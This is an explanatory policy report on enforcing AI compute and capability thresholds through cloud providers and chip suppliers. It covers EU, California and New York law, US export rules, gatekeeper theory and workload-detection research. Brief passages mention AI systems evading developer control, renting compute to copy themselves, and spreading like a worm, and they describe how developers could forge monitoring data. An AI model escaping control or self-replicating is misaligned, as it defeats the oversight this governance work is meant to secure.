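# Using cloud providers and chip suppliers to enforce limits on AI compute and capability

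## What limits on AI compute and capability exist, and whom do they bind?

Developers build the most capable AI systems by running tens of thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, and they need more chips to serve the finished systems to users. This computing power, known as compute, is expensive, and developers can estimate how much a training run will need before it starts. Lawmakers have therefore begun to use compute to identify which AI systems to regulate.

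A government can limit how much computing power goes into an AI system, or what the system may be able to do, in two ways. It can bind the developer (a direct limit), or it can instruct the firms that supply the computing power, from chip designers to cloud companies, to apply the limit to their customers (a delegated limit). The firms that apply a delegated limit are intermediaries. Both kinds of limit exist at the end of 2026. The European Union and California put duties on developers, and New York will do so from January 2027. A United States rule on remote access to AI chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences where data centers supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The developer laws and the American chip rules use different units, which causes a good deal of confusion.

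### Operations, speed and TPP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computing went into the model. Speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed.

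The total number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the number of seconds the run lasts. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that on average, perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They reach a total of 10^25 after about 29 days and 10^26 after about 290. With 100,000 such chips, 10^26 takes about 29 days. A limit on total operations and a limit on the size of the cluster (the group of chips working together) therefore bind different developers, since a developer can exceed the first by running a modest cluster for long enough, without coming near the second.

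The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. The trade outlet PYMNTS, for example, reported New York's threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second. A cluster would need a hundred billion of the chips in the example above to reach that speed.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export rules' measure of a chip's speed. It is roughly the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. If it runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000 because the numbers are half as long. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule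 that changed how officials treat applications to sell certain chips to China. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, officials now review applications case by case, instead of refusing them automatically, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The article gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

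Regulators also add up the TPP of many chips to get aggregate TPP. Under a US rule of January 2025, as the law firm Hogan Lovells described it, certain shipments with a combined TPP above 253 million, or about 16,000 of the chips just described, needed a certificate from the buyer, filed with BIS before the first export. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 of those chips. An official can use aggregate TPP to work out the maximum performance of a shipment, but not what anyone trained on the chips, because it doesn't include how long they ran.

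*The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no agreed standard for what counts toward a training run's total computing. Researchers' estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a very large and general body of data. The EU counts all computing used to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The California and New York statutes count the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. None of these totals includes the computing used to run the model once people are using it, which the article says can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude for a widely used system.

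### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, for example in cyberattack, above which a duty, licence requirement or ban applies. It reflects lawmakers' concerns more directly than any count of operations does, but somebody must run the tests, and they can do so only once a model exists.

For now, developers mostly set their own capability limits. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires the largest developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this risk as a foreseeable and material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction,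 committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The company decides how capable a model must be before it poses such a risk, and which tests show it. The company must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not appear to require it to use any.

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage at the start of the EU's AI Act, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever the best models improve.

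The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems independently and help New York's regulator review companies' safety frameworks. An Illinois law, SB 315, adds independent compliance audits from the start of 2027.

Lawmakers use training compute as a fallback because it is available when test results are not. A developer can estimate it before training, and others can check it afterwards. It also tracks performance, though unevenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* explains that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, while practical abilities sometimes improve in jumps. During GPT-3's development at OpenAI, early models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers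 think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that this scoring is often appropriate because some tasks, such as arithmetic, have only right or wrong answers.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate holds, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today will require about 6 × 10^24 in three years, which is below every threshold discussed in this section. Meanwhile, the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a threshold meant to cover a few exceptional models soon covers many ordinary ones. The article concludes that a compute threshold, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, should be used to select models for closer scrutiny, with some mechanism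 for updating the threshold.

### The supply chain

The path from a chip's design to a trained model involves several firms, each of which sells something different and has a different kind of leverage over its customers.

Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell the processors, which separate manufacturers usually make for them. The designers decide what the chips can do and which buyers get scarce stock first, but after the sale they know little about how anyone uses the chips. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines with memory and networking, and know who ordered the machines and where they were delivered. Resellers buy machines and sell them on, often across borders. They control the next sale, and each resale adds another contract between the designer and the eventual user.

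A data center operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling. Some operators also own the machines, while others house machines that belong to a tenant and control little besides physical access and power. A cloud provider rents out time on the machines. The largest, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, sell all kinds of computing, while specialised companies called neoclouds mainly rent out AI chips. The cloud provider is the only supplier that deals with the developer for as long as the computing continues. It meters use for billing and can close an account.

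The last party is the developer, who writes the code, chooses the data and holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Normally, only the developer knows what a given training run is for or what the resulting model can do.

A single company can fill several roles in this chain. Google designs chips, runs data centers, rents out computing and trains its own models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest proposal for using cloud companies as intermediaries, therefore counts firms that supply computing power only to themselves, such as Meta, as "compute providers". It argues that an AI company should not escape the rules by labelling its use as internal. The definition excludes services that only offer access to a finished model. It brings self-supplying firms under the rules, but they would still be reporting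 on themselves, and to that extent the limit on them would be direct rather than delegated.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU's threshold is the lowest of the three and has applied the longest. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 allow a developer to contest the presumption by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European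 Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. In effect, the EU uses a capability threshold, and the compute figure determines when a developer has to rebut the presumption that its model meets it.

*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, lists five duties that follow from classification. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against cyberattack.

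California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the two laws as identical apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started training one with the intention of exceeding it, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more obligations.

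California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation.

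New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the legislature replaced an earlier compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives 10 November 2026 as the opening date of the state's registration portal. A week later, the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

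| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | above 10^26 operations | above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | none | over $500 million a year | over $500 million a year |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | required | within 15 days | within 72 hours |

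There is no federal counterpart. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would also cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is still rewriting the clause on how far it would displace state laws. In December there was still no comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

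None of these thresholds is a cap. A developer may use 10^27 or 10^28 operations to train a model, but once it crosses a threshold it must complete paperwork, test the model and take security measures. The Commission has a separate power to restrict a model, but the operation count alone is not enough to trigger it.

Two provisions come nearer to a limit than the rest. The first is in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence requirement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the Act gives the regulator no ground for rejecting a complete filing. The specific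 penalty for not complying is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs. A full year of the daily fines is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

The other provision, which is in both state laws, makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above some level of hacking ability until certain safeguards are in place, the state can enforce that as a capability limit. The company can remove the limit if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

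### Who chooses, who measures, who cuts off

Deciding who should enforce a limit means deciding who chooses the number, who measures a given developer or chip against it, and who cuts off access for anything over the limit, if the law provides for a cutoff at all.

The EU legislature set its threshold at 10^25 operations, which the Commission can amend. Developers add up their own operations and notify the Commission. California's legislature chose 10^26 operations but let companies set their own capability thresholds and test against them. The state's Attorney General can sue for money, but nobody cuts off a developer's computing power. Suppliers of computing power have no role in either system. From 2027, however, California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other aims, whether parties other than the developer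 can verify who falls under them. Cloud providers are obvious candidates to do this because they have metering records.

The January 2026 chip rule divides the work differently. BIS set the TPP threshold, a chip's specifications determine whether it falls below that threshold, and BIS grants or refuses the licence. But the US government relies on the buyer in China or Macau to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" for this purpose. KYC duties require a business to verify its customer's identity and ownership and, in stricter forms, how the customer uses the service.

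A government can delegate each of the three jobs separately. For example, it could set the limit itself, rely on the developer's own measurements, and ask the cloud provider only to close the developer's account when instructed.

### Grades of delegation

How much governments ask of intermediaries varies just as widely. Heim and colleagues distinguish four roles for compute providers: securing models and data against theft, keeping records, verifying, and enforcing. They treat reporting to the authorities as a separate but related duty. The first role, security, is more a service to the developer than a check on it.

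The least demanding task for a cloud provider is to keep records of who rented how much computing power and for how long, so that investigators can trace a model to a real company after something has gone wrong. Its billing system already holds much of this information. Reporting goes further because the law requires the provider to send information to the government. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, was meant to make American providers report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

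Screening requires the provider to verify the customer's identity, and the provider may also have to confirm that the computing a developer declared matches the computing it used. The strongest measure is refusing service, where the provider turns away a developer without a licence, declines to run a model that breaks the rules, or shuts one down. Heim and colleagues point out that airlines already do most of this for governments by keeping passenger records, verifying identities and denying boarding.

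Mistakes do more harm as the tasks become more demanding. A wrong entry in a log harms nobody until someone acts on it, while a wrong refusal stops a lawful customer's work that day. Refusal also depends on proof that a customer is authorised, which the lighter tasks don't require. An airline can turn away a passenger who has no passport because states issue passports, but the EU, California and New York issue no licence to train a large model. The closest equivalent is the list that New York's regulator must publish of large developers with a disclosure statement on file. A cloud provider could check its customers against that list, but the RAISE Act doesn't require it to.

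## Why would a regulator go through suppliers instead of the developer?

A government that tells a cloud company to turn away an AI developer is using the company as what legal scholars call a gatekeeper, a party that can stop someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Accountants, for example, can stop a client's fraud by refusing to sign its accounts, and the law in many countries punishes them if they sign anyway. Lawyers have argued for forty years about when this approach works.

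### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out the theory that later writers build on. He defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who could disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He noted that in most fields it adds to the penalties on the wrongdoer rather than replacing them.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006), which describes how American law applied the idea to internet companies, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for requiring a gatekeeper to prevent misconduct. The misconduct must be serious and impossible to deter with any penalty the state could realistically impose on the wrongdoer. The gatekeeper must lack enough reason to intervene on its own. It must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or where else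 it could take its business. The law must also be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent parties, since a firm with policing duties may become harder for everyone to deal with.

He distinguished gatekeepers by what they do. A whistleblower tells the authorities about suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone uses a long relationship with a client to watch and influence what the client does. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes a later proposal, by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, that relies on whistleblowing. Gatekeepers would report their suspicions to the regulator but would not have to do anything more to stop the client. Gadinis and Mangels took the model from anti-money-laundering rules, which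 also inspired the first proposals for cloud companies.

If the law punished cloud companies only for what they knew, they would have a reason to avoid measuring their customers' work. Zittrain describes a similar incentive for online services in the 1990s. In 1991, CompuServe escaped liability for an allegedly defamatory newsletter because the court believed that it had no means of checking what users uploaded. Four years later, another court held its competitor Prodigy, which screened its message boards, to the stricter standard for publishers. Until Congress overrode that decision in 1996, a company was safer if it didn't check what its users posted.

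### Large companies as enforcers

Kraakman was thinking of lawyers and accountants, but Rory Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) showed that American agencies now give similar work to some of the largest companies, which he calls enforcer-firms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, expects Facebook to monitor how app developers protect privacy. A settlement after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill requires BP to audit the operators of offshore platforms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks, ordered American Express to watch independent debt collectors and call centers for deceptive practices. Enforcer-firms must reserve a right of inspection in their contracts and put pressure on partners who break the rules.

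Companies that police their business partners punish offenders mainly by ceasing to do business with them. Van Loo thinks this makes them stronger than auditors, because a company can replace an auditor who won't sign, while a call center may not survive the loss of American Express as a client. A cloud company falls between the two. Its customer, the developer, can leave, as an audited company can, but the developer can't work without chips, so a refusal is a serious threat if no other supplier has enough of them.

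Van Loo gives two main reasons for using enforcer-firms. First, they have more staff than the agencies. Goldman Sachs employed about 950 people in compliance in 2016, while the bureau had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. Second, they learn a lot about their partners in the ordinary course of business.

The staffing argument is strongest in an industry with many scattered firms. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a regulator could send inspectors to each of them. A developer that never registers is harder to inspect because the regulator doesn't know where to find it, but a cloud company would at least notice the size of its order.

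### From bank customers to AI developers

The proposal to enlist cloud companies grew out of a gap in export controls. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed addressing this by having cloud companies check their customers' identities, as banks do. They credited Microsoft, itself a large cloud company, and other researchers with suggesting such checks earlier.

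A bill in Congress would have banned remote access from China and Macau to the restricted chips. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected American cloud companies to lose business while China developed its own supply or found access elsewhere. They also thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones. An exporter can't recall a chip or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

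Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set and periodically revise a threshold in total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours they bill. Providers would have to verify customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would build up the staff to run the scheme, and the government would press other countries to adopt similar rules. Egan and Heim add that if providers confirmed that every large customer was a legitimate legal entity, an AI system could not rent computing power on its own account to make copies of itself.

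Egan and Heim first proposed that cloud providers check their customers' identities. A year later, they and a larger group proposed that providers also act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Heim and colleagues argue that governments rely on developers to describe their own work, which developers have growing reasons to obscure. Large computing clusters are easier to detect and count than other ingredients of AI, and their owners can deny people access. Most customers of a cloud provider use far too little computing to matter, so the provider can identify the few who need attention by how much they use.

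A cloud provider acting as a securer can protect all the developers who rent from it with one set of guards and network defences, which costs less than protecting each one separately. Providers already have strong commercial reasons to do this, so the securer role only partly meets Kraakman's requirement that private incentives be inadequate. A legal duty makes sense for protection beyond what customers will pay for, perhaps against theft by a foreign intelligence service.

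The provider's records would help investigators after an accident and show officials how national demand for computing is developing. The provider could also use them to verify developers' claims before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a developer declares that it used 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the California and New York thresholds, but the provider's meters show twice as many. The provider reports the difference and the regulator investigates. As an enforcer, the provider would take steps fixed in advance, and Heim and colleagues suggest that it could even disable a system that was spreading like a computer worm. They present these roles as a complement to the regulation of developers, and they say the proposal isn't yet ready for use.

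### Which suppliers meet the conditions?

Whether penalties can deter a developer depends on the developer, not on which supplier it uses. A large American developer has offices, revenue and executives within a court's reach. California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which may be too little to deter such a developer, but the legislature could raise the cap. Fines fail against a developer abroad with no American assets, or a shell company that exists for a single training run. They also come too late after a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth. Kraakman's first condition therefore favours enforcing through suppliers most clearly for foreign developers and for the gravest harms.

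Suppliers of every kind have too little reason of their own to refuse a dangerous customer, because they earn money from the sale and most of the harm would fall on strangers. Concern for their reputation might restrain them, but Gerner-Beuerle (2009), in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers*, points out that reputation disciplines a gatekeeper only in a competitive market where clients can tell careful firms from careless ones. He doubted that auditing was such a market, because four firms audited about 80 percent of public companies in the United States and Europe.

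Ownership of AI computing is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip ownership, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data don't cover every owner, and Epoch AI has also given the share as about two-thirds. The figures measure ownership, so they include chips that the companies keep for their own use.

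**A chip designer** can screen its direct buyers but do little else. Nvidia knows who those buyers are and can refuse most orders with little effort, but it can't see a forbidden training run, and it loses control once somebody resells the chips. It also can't easily refuse its biggest buyers, because four or five customers brought in about half of its data center revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Nvidia disclosures cited by Epoch AI. Some developers hardly need Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25 percent of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that share comes from chips Google designed itself. A designer therefore meets the reliability condition for small direct buyers who have no other source, but not for the largest developers. It meets the cost condition only for limits on who may buy chips, because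 enforcing a limit on training would require tracking the chips after the sale.

A large cloud company does much better on Kraakman's cost condition because its billing meters measure compute use, though how much they reveal about what a customer is doing is a separate technical question. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to a developer's code and data, providers can't currently verify whether it ran a particular safety test. The cloud company therefore fails the cost condition for capability thresholds and would have to rely on someone else's test results to enforce them.

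A large cloud company is only partly reliable as an enforcer. It can stop the work within minutes, but the biggest developers have more than one supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A refusal by one supplier would slow such a developer down, but only an order that bound all of them would stop it. A government could reach most of the world's AI computing power through five companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the 29 percent outside those five companies is roughly two to three times what OpenAI used. The remaining capacity is split among many owners, though, and a developer would struggle to assemble a large cluster from it quickly.

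The condition also requires that the gatekeeper be willing to act. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. If one of these cloud companies cut off its partner, it would lose the partner's fees and reduce the value of its investment.

**A neocloud** has the same ability to meter and disconnect customers, and it usually has no frontier model of its own to protect. But if one or two developers fill most of its data centers, refusing either could put it out of business. It also has to spread the cost of compliance staff over fewer customers. It can meet the conditions for an ordinary customer whose business it can afford to lose, but is unlikely to meet them for its main tenant. Exempting neoclouds would be worse, because customers refused by the large companies would go to them. Including them, however, means the regulator must supervise many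 more intermediaries, which reduces the advantage of dealing with five firms.

### The case for binding the developer

A direct limit puts the duty on the company that decides what to train. The public knows whom to blame if the company breaks the rule, and the company can itself challenge a bad rule in court. Van Loo warns that enforcement by private firms, by contrast, lacks transparency and the public consultation that precedes an ordinary regulation, and that courts are unlikely to overturn it.

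The developer also knows more about its own training than any supplier does. The EU counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation toward a model's training compute, and a developer may do them months apart with different providers. Each provider can measure the compute it supplied, but only the developer knows the total.

A regulator also has a wider choice of sanctions than a supplier. It can demand documents, impose a fine or order the developer to correct a particular fault. A supplier's main sanction is to end the relationship. That is far too severe for a late report and, as Van Loo observes, is much less effective when the other party has alternatives.

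A regulator that delegates enforcement to firms still has to supervise them. When several firms deal with the same partner, each may leave the checking to the others, and some check only for show. Van Loo describes an FTC lawsuit involving a company that had sent a telemarketer written warnings. Its representative explained that he was covering himself "so nobody can say that I never told them lol". Van Loo adds that nobody has properly tested how well the largest companies police others. There is some evidence that public inspection works. In a study he cites, more frequent visits by the Environmental Protection Agency lowered factories' pollution by about 3 percent. That effect is small, but there is no comparable measurement for enforcement by firms.

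A supplier can act as a check on a developer only if it is independent of that developer, and few suppliers of frontier computing are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* presumes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions mostly use their parent companies' machines, although Meta has signed deals to rent some. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing, but much of it comes from their investors. Both reportedly want to own more of it, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. If such plans go ahead, a rule that depends on companies renting out computing will cover a smaller share of frontier computing each year.

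### Can the same duties cover in-house computing?

Heim and colleagues count a company that supplies its own compute as a compute provider. Egan and Heim were more tentative in 2023. They thought it could be desirable to make such companies monitor themselves, and called for more research.

Extending the duties to developers that own their data centers helps prevent avoidance. If the duties covered only rented computing, a developer near the threshold could escape them by buying the machines, and the rule would give the largest developers a reason to do so. The extension also produces better evidence, because an inspector can compare the data center division's standardized chip-hour records with the total that the research division declared. The company would then have to falsify two sets of figures consistently, and more employees could expose it.

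Going through the supplier does much less for enforcement when the supplier and the developer belong to the same company. If Google's data center staff found that a Gemini training run had exceeded a legal limit, they would have to cut off another division of their own company, against the wishes of managers who answer to the same chief executive. Kraakman's reliability condition requires a gatekeeper who acts regardless of what the wrongdoer wants, but here the gatekeeper and the wrongdoer are one company. Van Loo draws a similar line between compliance departments, through which a firm regulates itself, and enforcer-firms, which police other companies.

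When a developer owns its cloud provider, the nearest outside supplier is the company that designs its chips, or the factory that makes them if the developer designs its own. Neither can monitor a training run, so a regulator that wants an independent check has to send its own inspectors or require an outside auditor. It is then regulating the developer directly, with the in-house provider's records as evidence.

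### Policing one's rivals

Some cloud companies compete with the developers they would police. Google sells computing power to Anthropic and offers its own Gemini models to the same customers, and Amazon and Microsoft train models too. Cloud companies with a duty to verify could learn when a rival is preparing a new model and how much it is spending. Van Loo raises this danger for enforcer-firms in general and cites Amazon, which studied its outside suppliers and then took over their line of business. Developers who feared the same might withhold information the provider needed for its checks.

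A provider that can refuse service may also be tempted to call a commercial decision a safety measure. If it has invested in the developer, its interests conflict. Google gains from Anthropic's success as a shareholder but may lose from it as a competitor, so a regulator can't easily tell which interest explains Google's decision to report or not.

Heim and colleagues acknowledged the concern in 2024, noting that the American and British competition authorities were already examining ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect a limited effect on competition because the duties would apply only to providers with large AI clusters and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. These thresholds would spare small businesses, but the customers still covered are the ones most likely to compete with the cloud companies.

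A narrower duty would give a cloud provider little opportunity to harm a competitor. The government could ask only for information that the provider already collects for billing, such as chip-hours, and have it close accounts only on an official's order. Where the checks require commercially sensitive information, Van Loo suggests using a public agency or an independent inspector. But the regulator would then have to employ the people who judge the evidence, and would lose most of the staffing advantage that made enforcer-firms attractive.

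## Can a cloud provider tell when a customer crosses a threshold?

A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. That is enough to apply a limit on cluster size. To apply a limit on the operations in one training run, the provider also needs to know what the customer did with the chips. A limit on capability would require examining the resulting model, which the provider doesn't do.

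### From the order to the invoice

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days. The provider has the customer's name, billing address and payment details, and it can log the internet addresses from which the customer's staff connect. It knows from the order the type and number of chips and the network that links them. Once the work begins, the provider measures how long the customer holds each machine and how much data enters and leaves the cluster. For maintenance, its engineers also track power consumption and the traffic between machines. Some providers record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, who said they already often use such readings to tune their services.

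The provider doesn't normally see the customer's code, training data, training settings or finished model. These are all on the provider's own machines, so the barrier is partly contractual. Standard terms let the provider look at customer data only with permission, when it must to keep the cluster running, or when the law requires it.

A regulator could trust some of these records more than others. A customer can give a false name and address. It can also change its pattern of power use and network traffic, though this would probably slow its work. But it has almost no way to alter the provider's own record of the chips and hours it used.

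### Who is the customer?

Heim and colleagues propose that providers vet anyone who asks for a cluster large enough to train a frontier model the way banks vet high-risk clients. The provider would find out who ultimately owns the company and, if necessary, commission an intelligence report on it.

A determined customer can still evade detection. Tim Fist, who co-wrote that proposal, pointed out in Welch (2024), *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, that anyone who can afford a frontier training run can also afford false papers and shell companies.

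The November 2026 rule on remote access depends heavily on this step. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers a company based elsewhere if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country. A provider can't tell from metering who owns a customer, so it could count every chip correctly and still miss a customer that the rule covers.

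### Is the customer training a model?

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. The hardware a customer orders can help rule out some uses. Fist notes that a customer with 20,000 H100s on a high-speed network is probably not hosting a blog. But the same cluster could train a model, serve a finished one to millions of users, or run a scientific simulation.

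Large training runs have a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange results with each other at regular intervals, and have little contact with the internet. A model serving the public, by contrast, receives questions and sends answers all day.

Heim and colleagues outline a procedure in which a provider first lists which of its clusters are large enough for frontier training. It then collects readings from known jobs on those clusters and uses them to set simple cutoffs or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into categories. When a customer rents a listed cluster, the provider asks what it is for, compares the answer with the classifier's result, and investigates if the two don't match or the result is uncertain.

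In 2024 the evidence for such classifiers was thin. Heim and colleagues cited one, trained on data from a computing cluster at MIT, that was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. They warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

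*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine basic readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work on nine chip models. The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

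That last figure matters a great deal to a provider with many customers. The test classified readings in 30-second windows, so out of 10,000 windows with no training in them, about 306 would set off a false alarm. A provider can reduce the problem by monitoring only its largest clusters and waiting to see whether an alarm persists. It can also change the classifier's cutoff. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting that misses little, and a provider to prefer one that raises few false alarms about paying customers. The provider will choose the setting unless the law fixes it.

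The largest machines in the study held eight chips, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands. Larger jobs may be easier to classify, since the classifier did very well on jobs spread over several chips, but nobody has shown that it would be as accurate on a frontier cluster.

The readings are also reliable only if the software reporting them is. A customer who rents machines doesn't control the provider's monitoring system, but a developer that owns its data center controls its own and could forge the numbers. To avoid relying on such software, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They took 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent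 accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's weights at the end of each step, which never happens during inference.

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. This rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and the paper's method tracks the drift. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

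All of that data came from a simulation. The method also judged each five-minute period separately. A day has 288 of these, so at a 1 percent false alarm rate, a facility that only served finished models would set off about three false alarms a day unless the regulator combined results over a longer time. In the simulated facility, one job accounted for 90 percent of the peak power. That could be true of a developer's own data center, but not of a cloud building shared by many tenants.

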